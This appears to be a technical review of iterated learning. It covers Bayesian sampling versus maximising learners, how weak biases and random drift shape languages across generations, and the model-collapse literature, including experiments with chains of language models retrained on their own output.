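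Dowman and colleagues report the long-run probability of a single language of each type. Multiplying by the number of languages of that type gives these shares:

| Classes of the four meanings | Number of languages | Prior | m = 10 | m = 6 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 2.3% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three the same, one different | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two pairs | 36 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
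| One pair, two others | 144 | 53% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| All different | 24 | 8.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Under the prior, a particular regular language is 1.7 times as probable as a particular language with four different classes. After many generations with ten examples each, the regular language is more than 4,000 times as probable. A chain of samplers would have stayed at the figures in the prior column for every value of m.

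Suppose each learner sees three examples. It must then guess the class of at least one of the four meanings, and the most probable guess is always the class that is most common among the meanings it has seen, even if the margin is small. So if the predecessor's language has two pairs and the learner sees both members of one pair and one of the other, it places the fourth meaning with the complete pair and ends up with a three-to-one language. No learner ever adopts a language of two pairs, and none can adopt a language with four different classes, because none sees all four meanings. When learners see more examples, they guess less often, and the regular languages lose some of their share.

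Irregular forms still enter the chain through mistakes. When a learner sees a meaning only once, with an unexpected class, the example is 57 times as probable if the exception is real as if the speaker made a mistake. The prior favours the completely regular language over one with a single exception by only 1.3 to 1, so the learner accepts the exception, and would do so even at 4 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on how the prior ranks the languages, but often not on how strong the preference is.

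Kirby's lecture *Simulating Language 8* compares two learners with the same order of preferences. After seeing three verbs with the same pattern, one gives a 26 per cent chance that the fourth will follow it, and the other gives 57 per cent. But if the learners always pick the most probable hypothesis (MAP learners), chains of either kind end with the same distribution of languages.

Smith and Kirby (2008), in *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, use a smaller version of the model that also includes learners with no preference. It has three meanings, three classes and three examples, with an error rate of one in ten. Without a bias, completely regular languages make up 11 per cent of the long-run distribution. A weak bias gives these languages a prior share of only 12 per cent, and a stronger one gives them 30 per cent, but in both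 cases their long-run share is 75 per cent. In a chain of MAP learners, adding a slight preference has a large effect, and strengthening it further may have none.

In a version with eight meanings, Dowman and colleagues also made some meanings more common than others. The common ones were more often irregular. A learner is likely to see a common meaning and can copy its class, but it has to guess the class of a rare one. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs are all irregular in the past tense. The model's prior doesn't distinguish between common and rare meanings, so the pattern in the model comes entirely from how the language passes between learners.

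### Rules between sampling and maximising

A real learner need not follow either rule strictly. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths proposed a family of rules that runs from one to the other, in which the learner adopts hypothesis h with probability proportional to

[P(d | h) × P(h)]ʳ

When r = 1, the learner samples from the posterior. As r increases, it chooses the more probable hypotheses more often, and in the limit of infinite r it always picks the most probable one.

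With α = 0.6, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, a learner who sees an uninformative object picks the favoured language with probability 0.6ʳ/(0.6ʳ + 0.4ʳ). This is 0.60 for r = 1, 0.69 for r = 2 and 0.88 for r = 5. Combining it with the choices after informative objects gives the long-run probability of the favoured language:

| r | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
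| 5 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| infinite | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A modest tendency to maximise raises a prior of 0.6 well above its starting value but hardly affects a prior of 0.51. It takes an r of around 50 to affect a prior of 0.51 as much as r = 5 affects a prior of 0.6. So the finding that the strength of a bias is irrelevant holds only for learners who maximise strictly, or very nearly so. For learners who maximise less strictly, a stronger bias still leads to a stronger pattern, and a very slight bias may stay slight.

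### Which rule people follow

Sampling is a reasonable rule because people tend to match probabilities. MAP is also reasonable because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, it gives the learner the best chance of adopting the language that produced the data. In the two-language example, if speakers follow the prior of 0.6, a MAP learner ends up with its predecessor's language 78 per cent of the time and a sampler 71 per cent. Many of the older simulations also used learners that chose the shortest description of a language and its data, which is equivalent to MAP choice under a suitable prior.

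Probability matching doesn't by itself show that learners sample from their posterior, because learners who pick the most probable hypothesis can produce it too. Suppose a person hears one name for an object seven times in ten and then uses it seven times in ten. She may have sampled a rate from her posterior, or she may have chosen the most probable rate, 0.7, and used the name that often. The Berkeley naming experiment compared the two rules more directly and favoured sampling, though the fit was imperfect. Smith (2009) calls the choice between the rules "ultimately an empirical question" in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*.

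Smith and Kirby supposed that the choice rule and the prior are both inherited, and asked which combination natural selection would favour if people benefit from sharing a language with their neighbours. In their model, each community has already settled on one language, and communities differ in which one. A learner does well if it adopts the same language as other learners who hear the same community. They then introduced a single learner of one type into a large population of another and compared its success with the majority's.

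A maximiser with a weak bias towards regularity does 1.12 times as well as the majority in a population of unbiased samplers, and 1.39 times as well among strongly biased samplers. Among biased maximisers, an unbiased sampler does only 0.38 times as well as the majority, and a strongly biased sampler 0.60 times as well. Maximisers therefore spread through populations of samplers, but samplers cannot spread through populations of biased maximisers. This is because maximisers who hear the same language tend to agree on it, whereas two samplers with identical posteriors may choose differently.

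Maximisers with weak and strong biases make the same choices and so do equally well, which means selection doesn't act on the strength of the bias. Smith and Kirby add that if a strong bias has some biological disadvantage, selection will favour the weakest bias that still has an effect. In a preliminary analysis of the power-r rules, they found that learners with higher r did better and that strength mattered little once learners had any tendency to maximise. In the two-language example, however, strength still matters at r = 5, where priors of 0.6 and 0.51 lead to quite different outcomes.

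This argument shows what evolution would favour under a particular measure of success, one based on exactly what MAP choice is good at. The measure leaves out any benefit from keeping several possibilities open or adapting when a community's language changes. The argument is a reason to take maximising seriously as a model of human learners, but people's behaviour in experiments is more direct evidence, and so far it doesn't clearly support maximising. The argument also doesn't extend to neural networks, because developers choose their learning rules.

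### Why a strong pattern does not prove a strong bias

If learners sample hypotheses, their prior can in principle be read from the outcomes of a long chain of learners. A pattern found in 95 per cent of languages would then have a prior probability of 0.95. Many linguists have similarly taken a universal feature of language as a sign of a strong innate constraint. Culbertson and Kirby (2016), in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, give the example of a proposed word-order rule that no human language may break.

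They argue that such universals are compatible with weak biases, which cultural transmission has strengthened. In their view, transmission also leaves natural selection little to act on between a weak bias and a strict constraint, because both lead to similar languages. Selection can still act on the difference between a weak bias and none, since even a slight preference can change a population's language. They conclude that any innate biases specific to language are more likely to be weak than strict. This conclusion depends on MAP choice or something close to it, and Kirby says in his lecture that culture has this effect "if (and only if)" learners pick the best hypothesis.

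For MAP learners, the outcome can overstate or understate the bias. In the gavagai example, a chain that speaks one language 95 per cent of the time is consistent with any prior from just above 0.5 to just below 0.95. A chain that speaks it 76 per cent of the time may have learners with a prior of 0.9 who rarely see ambiguous data. An observer needs to know the choice rule, how often the data are ambiguous and how often speakers make mistakes to work out the bias.

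Smith found that the inference can also fail for samplers if they learn from several people. In his model, each learner in a very large population hears three utterances, each from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, but must adopt a single language. If learners make mistakes one time in twenty and each language starts with the same number of speakers, the favoured language reaches 98 per cent of the population whether its prior is 0.6 or 0.51. If each learner hears only one person, the samplers return to their prior as usual.

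This happens because these learners wrongly assume that everything they hear comes from one language. When two utterances fit one language and one fits the other, the likelihoods favour the majority by 19 to 1, although the utterances split only 2 to 1. The more common language therefore gains speakers in each generation. With a prior of 0.6 for one language, the other still takes over if fewer than about 45 per cent of people speak the favoured language at first.

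Dediu (2009) also studied populations more complex than a single teacher and a single learner, but reached a different result. The difference between samplers and maximisers disappeared, and both behaved more like samplers in a simple chain. Both studies show that conclusions from chains with one learner per generation may not carry over to groups. Smith suggests that his samplers might return to their prior after all if they allowed for the possibility that their data came from several people with different languages.

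## How the amount of data passed on changes the outcome

One habit can take over a chain even if no learner prefers it. Suppose a learner sees 100 replies, 60 of which open with a compliment, and adopts that rate. It then writes 100 replies, each with a 60 per cent chance of opening with a compliment, and the next learner copies whatever rate turns up among them. In the Beta model, such a learner has a flat prior, which favours no rate over another, and always picks the most probable rate. After enough generations, either every reply opens with a compliment or none does.

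### Drift

Let p be the rate a learner copies and N the number of replies it passes on. The rate among those replies, p′, equals p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. A convenient measure of the variation in the replies is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two replies picked at random differ. The average of p′² is p² + p(1 − p)/N, so

average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/N)

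With N = 100, expected variation falls by 1 per cent in each generation, so about 37 per cent is left after 100 generations. These figures are averages over many chains. Some chains will have lost all their variation by then, and others will still be close to an even split.

Once all the replies in a batch are alike, the next learner copies a rate of 0 or 100 per cent, and the chain can never leave it, unlike a chain of samplers. If a habit starts at 60 per cent, its expected rate stays at 60 per cent throughout. Since every chain ends at 0 or 100 per cent, the habit must become universal with probability 0.6. With N = 100, a chain takes about 135 generations on average to reach either end. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, simulated 25 such chains that started at 20 per cent, with 100 samples per generation, and each one ended at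 0 or 100 per cent.

Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model, in which a gene variant spreads or disappears through random sampling alone. *Words as alleles* connects it to Bayesian learners who pass on word frequencies, and *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the loss of diversity in language models the same way, with words in place of gene variants. Blythe (2011) proposes this random drift as a null model for language change, to be ruled out before accepting any other explanation. Likewise, if a habit takes over in a single chain of language models, that alone is weak evidence that the models are biased towards it.

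Drift is extremely slow for common habits and large datasets. If each generation passes on 100,000 replies, the expected variation takes about 69,000 generations to halve. Rare items are much more likely to disappear. Suresh and colleagues show that how long a word lasts in a chain is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, the chance of a word disappearing within ten generations is 84 per cent if it occurred once, 18 per cent if it occurred ten times, and about one in 30 million if it occurred a hundred times.

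### Adding to the data instead of replacing them

So far, each generation has learned only from its immediate predecessor's output. Suppose instead that developers keep the original 100 replies and add 100 new ones in each generation, and that every model copies the rate in the whole pool. The first new batch makes up half of the pool, so a chance deviation in that batch moves the pool's rate by only half as much. Variance goes with the square, so the loss of variation is a quarter of what it would have been. The next batch makes up a third of the pool and causes a ninth of the loss. The share of variation that survives is

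(1 − 1/(4N)) × (1 − 1/(9N)) × (1 − 1/(16N)) × …

The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, so the total loss stays below about 0.645/N however long the chain runs. With N = 100, the pool keeps about 99.4 per cent of its variation. A habit that starts at 60 per cent typically ends within about four percentage points of 60.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of the pool's size from the effect of keeping old data. It considers a case in which the training set grows just as fast as the pool, but each generation replaces all of it with new output from the latest model. The losses are then proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit, so the error in the paper's model grows without bound, but only with the logarithm of the number of generations. In the compliment example, 96 per cent of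 the variation would survive 100 generations, and losing half of it would take about 10³⁰ generations. Keeping the old data makes the total loss finite instead of infinite, but with this much new data the unlimited loss would build up too slowly for anyone to observe.

### How much data the original hypothesis needs

In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang ask how quickly the training data must grow for a chain of Bayesian samplers to keep its first hypothesis when each learner sees only its predecessor's output. With a fixed amount of data, each learner has a small chance of adopting a different hypothesis. Over an endless chain these chances add up, and the learners return to their prior. But the chance of switching falls exponentially with the number of examples, so increasing the data slightly at each step can keep the total chance below any chosen limit.

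They prove that for a finite set of n hypotheses, it is enough to give learner t

mₜ = (4/d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p₁))

examples. Here p₁ is the prior probability of the original hypothesis, and ε is the risk of losing it that one is willing to accept. The distance d measures how different the original hypothesis is from its nearest rival. To calculate d², take each possible observation, multiply its probabilities under the two hypotheses and take the square root. Then add up these roots, square the sum and subtract it from one.

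The warm assistant opens with a compliment nine times in ten and the plain assistant one time in ten, so d² is 0.64. Suppose the chain starts with a plain assistant, which has a prior of 0.4, and the acceptable risk is 5 per cent. The first learner then needs 29 replies, the tenth 44, the hundredth 58 and the thousandth 72. With these amounts, every learner, however late in the chain, will be plain with probability at least 0.95, even though their priors favour warm. Learners need far more data when the hypotheses are hard to tell apart. If the two assistants opened with compliments 50 and 55 per cent of the time, the first learner would need about 7,350 replies and the hundredth about 14,700.

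This slow growth is enough because the hypotheses are separate. A learner either recovers the original exactly or misses it, and enough data make a miss very unlikely. If the hypothesis is a quantity that can take any value, such as the mean of a bell curve, each learner's estimate will be slightly off, and the errors accumulate as they do in drift. In this case, Chazelle and Wang prove that it is enough for the data to grow slightly faster than linearly with the number of generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also obtains an error bound that stays finite with growth of this kind. Chazelle and Wang found that the requirement drops to roughly logarithmic growth if learners pick their teachers at random, because some of the data then come from early in the chain, much as they do with a pool.

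### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the loss of variation in AI models with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare events, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. For a model that copies frequencies exactly, their argument is the drift calculation above. They also prove that if each model fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance eventually falls to zero. Real models add other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution or training may fail to find it.

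In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Each model received passages of 64 tokens from the original articles and wrote the next 64, and these continuations became the training data for the next generation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on the original test articles. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

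The results reflect the decoding method as well as drift, because the models wrote with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step and returns the best one it finds. This over-represents text to which the model already assigns high probability, so rare phrasings would disappear faster than under plain sampling. In a further run, the researchers penalised repetition, which made the results worse.

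Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that Shumailov and colleagues had assumed developers discard old data, whereas data on the web mostly accumulates. They proved that in linear regression, the error with an accumulating dataset never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error, even though the real data's share of the pool shrinks towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, provided the datasets are large. If developers discard the old data instead, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. The π²/6 bound is the sum from the compliment example plus 1, which accounts for the first model's error.

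Much of the disagreement since then has been about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts error that is significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. The same chain can collapse by one definition and not by the other. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is about 1.6 times that of the first model, which is not collapse by the first definition. But the pool is now 100 times its original size, and that much natural data would have cut the error to a hundredth of the first model's. The chain's error is therefore more than 160 times what natural data would have given, which is collapse by the second definition.

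The same ambiguity affects the claim that a tiny amount of synthetic text is enough to ruin a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop models from improving as datasets grow. That is a serious problem for a developer who expects more data to improve a model, but it doesn't mean that successive models get steadily worse. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also object to treating a fixed share of real data as essential. They note that an earlier proof showed that such a share is sufficient for stability, which some readers could take to mean that chains without one must collapse.

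*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data across generations prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, and that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that chains which mix in human data need more of it than earlier analyses implied. In experiments with diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that output stayed stable when 90 per cent of each generation's data was fresh. The survey in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that small amounts of synthetic data can cause serious harm or bring a benefit, depending on the setting, so a single safe proportion seems unlikely.

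### When drift and bias act together

Drift has no preferred direction, so if several chains start from the same model, different habits should win in different chains, and the average over the chains should stay where it began. A bias moves all the chains the same way. Drift and bias also respond differently to the amount of data. The table below shows the chance that compliments, which start at 60 per cent, become universal when the learners that copy exactly are given a slight bias, which raises the odds of a compliment by 1 per cent in each generation. The chances are calculated with a standard approximation from population genetics.

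| Replies passed on | Expected variation left after 100 generations, no bias | Compliments become universal, no bias | Compliments become universal, slight bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.01% | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 60% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% | over 99.9% |

With ten replies per generation, chance determines the outcome before the bias can have much effect, while with a thousand, chance almost never leads to an outcome that goes against the bias. Larger datasets thus protect a chain of models from collapse but make a weak, persistent bias more certain to dominate eventually, though this may take hundreds of generations. The bias is then amplified relative to the first model, which can happen without any general loss of quality.

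Accumulating data has a less uniform effect on bias than on drift. The assistants described earlier share a prior that favours a 60 per cent rate and counts as much as 1,000 replies. When each generation replaced the data, a chain that started at 90 per cent moved halfway back to 60 at every step. If each generation instead adds 1,000 replies to a pool that began with 1,000 at 90 per cent, the expected rate still falls to 75 per cent for the first learner, but it stays there for every later one. Each new batch matches, on average, what the model that wrote it had already inferred from the pool, so on average it doesn't change the next learner's estimate. The growing pool also outweighs the prior, and the chain never gets back to 60.

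Unlike drift, a bias in how models write does not weaken with more training data. Suppose each model learns the rate of compliments in its data exactly but then writes them more often, closing a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100 per cent. If the rate starts at 60 per cent, after ten generations it reaches 86 per cent in the data if each batch replaces the last, and 67 per cent if the batches accumulate. After 100 generations, the rates are practically 100 per cent and 74 per cent. When batches accumulate, each new one makes up a smaller share of the pool (1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on), but the sum of these shares has no limit. Keeping old data therefore only delays this bias, although it protects well against drift.

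### A test on two language models

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests for both effects in two seven-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had it write the next 50,000, and repeated this for ten generations, with five runs per condition. This is reinitialised training with replaced data. Some chains began with ordinary text and others with artificial text from a grammar without irregular forms.

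The share of regular verb forms in LLaMA-2's English output rose from 62 to 87 per cent, and German and Turkish showed the same trend. Rare irregular verbs became regular first. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" remained until about the tenth. The number of distinct words also halved, from about 28,400 to 14,200. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32 per cent of its original diversity, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Clefts ("it was Anna who called") and rhetorical questions disappeared early, but simple transitive sentences remained throughout.

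Compositionality, measured by how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure, rose and then fell. LLaMA-2's score increased from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then dropped to 0.31 by the tenth. Performance on a separate test, in which the models translated new sentences into logical form, also rose and then fell. The researchers consider this their most important result because ordinary accounts of collapse predict only decline. They think repeated learning first makes language more systematic and then, because nothing rewards successful communication, removes useful distinctions.

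Two controls test this explanation. If the early rise in the other chains came merely from cleaning up messy data, the chains that began with perfectly regular text should show no early rise. Their score did rise, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence. The second control is more convincing. Discarding a random 30 per cent of the passages in each generation made almost no difference, with a final score of 0.33. Discarding the 30 per cent that another model rated worst on question answering, consistency and summarisation gave a final score of 0.48. The benefit therefore came from which passages were removed, and using a judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result.

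Drift cannot explain the rise in regularity, because it leaves expected frequencies unchanged and all five runs ended between 0.85 and 0.89. A shared bias is the natural explanation. It may come partly from the settings used to produce the text, which favoured probable words. When the settings favoured them less, the final regularity was 0.81 instead of 0.87, so most of the increase remained. Sampling error probably explains some of the lost vocabulary, because many words in any corpus occur only once or twice. It does not explain the loss of clefts well, because they should appear far too often in 50,000 passages to vanish by chance in a few generations.

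The researchers also interpret the state at generation ten as the models' implicit prior. The close agreement between runs, and between chains with different starting texts, fits this interpretation. But the researchers' own fitted rate implies that about a sixth of the change was still to come, and fine-tuning may not resemble posterior sampling closely enough for the chain to end at a prior.

Their comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. They report that the pattern of loss "closely match[es] human behavioral data", with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But according to the graph's caption, this number measures how well a curve fits the language models' own results. The human curve comes from *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning* (Morgan and Levy, 2016), which studied word order in phrases such as "bread and butter" and found that the more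 common a phrase is, the more firmly people stick to one order. In the language models, rare constructions lost the most variety, so the relationship with frequency appears to be the opposite.

Even a good match between people and models would not show that they share a mechanism, because drift alone can make rare forms disappear first. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) make this point about human language, where learners hear fewer examples of a rare word, so the proportions of its variants fluctuate more from one learner to the next. The researchers who ran the model experiment attribute the early loss of clefts and rhetorical questions to their dependence on context, but how common a construction was at the start accounts for about half of the differences in how long constructions survived. They acknowledge that they ran no parallel experiment with people, which would be needed to settle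 the question.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified networks whose successive generations can settle on well-structured data and stay there, so a chain of networks does not have to end in decline. Its mathematics leaves out the nonlinear steps that real language models depend on.

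## Whether language models sample or maximise

A Bayesian learner adopts its hypothesis in a single step, either by sampling it or by taking the most probable one. Language models have no such step. Training fits the weights to data, the examples in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and a setting called temperature affects which words the model writes. Maximising can happen at any of these points, and its effect on a chain of models depends on where it happens.

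### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one according to these probabilities. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lowering τ below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and near zero the model almost always writes the most likely token.

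Suppose a single token decides whether an assistant opens with a compliment, and the assistant has learned to do so with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.8, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66 to 1, so 62.4 per cent of replies open with a compliment. If the successor learns this rate exactly and samples at the same temperature, the odds rise again, and after ten generations the rate is 98 per cent. Training on more data would slow random drift, but it would not slow this change. If the habit starts at 40 per cent instead, it falls to 2 per cent over ten generations. A temperature below 1 amplifies whichever behaviour is already more common in the data, whereas the MAP learners in the two-language example end up mostly with the language their prior favours, whichever one they start from.

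The difference also appears within one generation. In the example of the warm and plain assistants, if the learner's two replies disagree, its posterior for warm is 0.6. A MAP learner adopts the warm style and opens with a compliment 90 per cent of the time. A learner that averages over both hypotheses does so 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). Lowering the averaging learner's temperature to 0.5 raises this to 66 per cent, and at a temperature near zero every reply opens with a compliment.

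Even at temperature zero, a model may not write the most probable reply, because it picks the most probable token at each step. For example, a reply might begin with "Great" with probability 0.6 and then continue in one of ten equally likely ways, or begin with "The" with probability 0.4 and continue in only one way. The model would start with "Great" and write a reply with probability 0.06, although the reply that begins with "The" has probability 0.4.

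*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* used a temperature of 0.8 in its main chains and, at each step, excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5 per cent of the probability. If a model would use one wording 96 per cent of the time and another 4 per cent, such a cut-off eliminates the second in one generation. The study treats lower temperature as a tighter bottleneck, comparable to giving each learner fewer examples. In the theory, however, samplers return to their prior no matter how few examples they get. Low temperature changes how learners produce data, and if their successors don't allow for this, the chain settles somewhere other than the prior.

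### An argument that models maximise

Ren and colleagues argue that chains of language models behave like chains of MAP learners. Their first proposition is about Bayesian learners in general. If all learners share a prior and each adopts its most probable hypothesis, then after enough generations every learner will put all its belief on one hypothesis, located at a peak of the prior. (If there is a selection step, it is a peak among the hypotheses that the selection allows.)

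The proof compares the chain with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. A MAP learner with m examples picks the hypothesis h that maximises

(1/m) × log P(h) + the average of log P(d | h) over the m examples

The proof replaces the average over these m examples with an average over all the data that the predecessor might have produced. This removes the randomness, so the chain can climb steadily towards a peak.

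For hypotheses that are clearly separate, this step removes too much. When the average runs over everything the predecessor might produce, no hypothesis fits better than the predecessor's own, h′. The learner will leave h′ for h only if

log P(h) − log P(h′) > m × D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse h predicts the data from h′ than h′ does. For a plain predecessor and the warm hypothesis, D is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, but the prior's advantage is only ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A plain assistant would therefore have plain successors for ever, even with one example per generation. In the exact chain with two replies per generation, plain assistants do have warm successors 19 per cent of the time, because the two replies sometimes disagree by chance. The randomness that the proof leaves out is what moves the chain towards the peak.

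If the hypothesis is a quantity such as the mean of a bell curve, D is tiny for neighbouring values. Each learner moves a little towards the prior's peak, but noise keeps the estimates spread out, as in the Beta model. Suppose the prior is also a bell curve and counts as much as k observations. In the long run, the variance of the MAP learners' estimates is m/(2m + k) times the prior's variance. This fraction approaches one half as m grows, because larger samples weaken the pull of the prior as much as they reduce the noise. MAP learners' estimates therefore end up less spread out than those of samplers, whose variance equals the prior's, but they don't converge to a single point at any sample size above zero.

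Ren and colleagues acknowledge part of this. For small samples, they rely on the link to stochastic EM, in which the learners' hypotheses centre only roughly on the peak and do not all concentrate there. They also note that very large samples slow the chain.

Their second proposition connects the theory to language models. When a model writes new examples after reading examples that a copy of itself wrote, they argue, it in effect picks the most probable hypothesis and then writes from that. The proof starts from the standard formula for a Bayesian prediction:

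P(new data | examples) = Σ P(new data | h) × P(h | examples), summed over all hypotheses

This is an average over hypotheses. To reduce it to a single hypothesis, Ren and colleagues use Xie and colleagues' 2022 result that the probability of every hypothesis except the true one shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows without limit.

With few examples, several hypotheses keep a substantial probability, so averaging over them is not the same as choosing one. Learners who average produce the same chain of data as samplers, so they too return to the prior. The proposition is right when there are many examples, but samplers and MAP learners then make nearly the same choice. Whether a learner samples or maximises matters only when the examples leave real doubt, and the proof does not apply then. A model that follows the formula and generates text at a temperature of 1 should behave like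 a sampler.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the same kind of averaging. Its model trains entirely on synthetic languages, with a new one for every training sequence. To get the lowest possible loss, a predictor has to weight each language by how well it explains the tokens so far and average their predictions. As the text gets longer, the weight concentrates on the right language and the predictions sharpen. Next-token training pushes a network towards this averaging, though the trained network only approximates it.

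Averaging can still have an effect like maximising if a model writes its replies in separate conversations. Within one conversation, its earlier replies become evidence for its later ones, so a model that happens to begin warmly tends to stay warm, as if it had sampled the warm hypothesis. In separate conversations, earlier replies don't affect later ones, so the averaging learner from the earlier example would write 100 replies, each with a 58 per cent chance of a compliment. If its successor assumes that they all came from one assistant that was either warm or plain, even 51 compliments against 49 favour warm by 81 to 1. The successor becomes almost certain of the warm hypothesis about 95 per cent of the time, instead of adopting it 60 per cent of the time. Smith's samplers who learned from several people amplified the majority for the same reason.

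### Causal rules and acronyms

Ren and colleagues ran some of their prompt-based chains without a selection step. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B, all now old models. In one task, a light turns on if certain objects are present. A rule marks each of five objects as "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. A model reads a few examples, writes a rule that might explain them, and uses it to write examples for the next model. The researchers could calculate the probability the model assigned to each of the 243 rules by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the written rule.

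The entropy of this belief is about 5.5 when all 243 rules are equally probable and zero when the model is certain of one. It fell almost to zero over the generations in runs with various rules, various starting examples and five random seeds. Lower temperatures made it fall faster.

Here the temperature directly affects which hypothesis the model picks, because the model writes the rule out. If a model wrote rules in proportion to their posterior probability, a temperature of 0.1 would correspond roughly to r = 10 in the family of rules between sampling and MAP choice, so some of the maximising comes from the temperature the experimenters chose. Low entropy is also compatible with sampling. The first model had only a few ambiguous examples, while later models received examples written from a single rule, so they may have been less uncertain. In a chain of samplers, each model can put nearly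 all its probability on one rule, and the rule can still change from time to time.

The researchers then tested how a prior bias fared against evidence of different strengths. They renamed the fifth object "screen" and added hints to the instructions, such as "Turn off the screen after the experiment", which made rules with the screen "off" more probable in advance. Six versions of the hint gave six strengths of bias. The true rule did not specify whether the screen was on or off. Four objects turned the light on in the strong-evidence condition, compared with one in the weak-evidence condition, which tended to produce more examples that counted against the hint. With weak evidence, belief that the screen was off rose to nearly 100 per cent in five of the six versions, and it rose faster with a stronger hint. With strong evidence, the bias took over less easily.

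This is the paper's best evidence for maximising, since samplers with six different priors should settle at six different levels. However, the researchers could not measure the prior, because a model needs at least one example before it can propose a rule. If five of the hints had pushed the prior close to 100 per cent, samplers would have produced the same curves.

Another test used ten target rules and eight starting examples. The examples fitted one rule with the screen off and another with a different screen value. The final rule had the screen off in 70 and 80 per cent of runs for two versions of GPT-3.5 and 90 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku, but only 20 per cent for Mixtral. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bias grew to some extent in every case. That is doubtful for Mixtral, since picking one of the three values at random would turn the screen off 33 per cent of the time. The final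 rules also explained only 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight starting examples on average, so the chains lost much of the original evidence.

In the acronym task, the models read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, without ever stating a hypothesis. The new acronyms became the examples for the next generation. An acronym counted as easy if it was also one of the 60,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English. The researchers expected a bias towards easy acronyms because language models tend to prefer common words.

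| Easy acronyms among the first 20 | Share of easy acronyms at the end |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |

The share rose from every starting point, but the chains that began with two easy acronyms ended far below the others and varied widely. In theory, the starting data should not matter in the end, though Ren and colleagues note that they can affect how fast the bias grows. These chains were probably too short for the effect of the starting data to disappear. Four of the five results are consistent with MAP choice, but also with sampling from a prior that puts about 95 per cent on easy acronyms. The experiment is good evidence that the models' own preferences came to outweigh the starting examples, but only weak evidence about whether the models sample or maximise.

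### Reading a prior from a chain

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, assume that models sample, in which case the end of a long chain reveals their prior. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps with GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and put it into the next prompt. Because the program picked ages by a known rule, GPT-4 affected the chain only through its predictions.

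The most common answers about lifespans, film takings, baking times and other everyday quantities matched those from similar chains of people, although the researchers had to compare graphs by eye. They also tested whether the prior recovered for causes and effects could predict other judgements by GPT-4. Its predictions correlated with those judgements at 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent one. A flat prior achieved 0.85 and 0.72, and its typical error was slightly smaller for preventive causes, so the recovered prior was at best a little more useful than a flat one.

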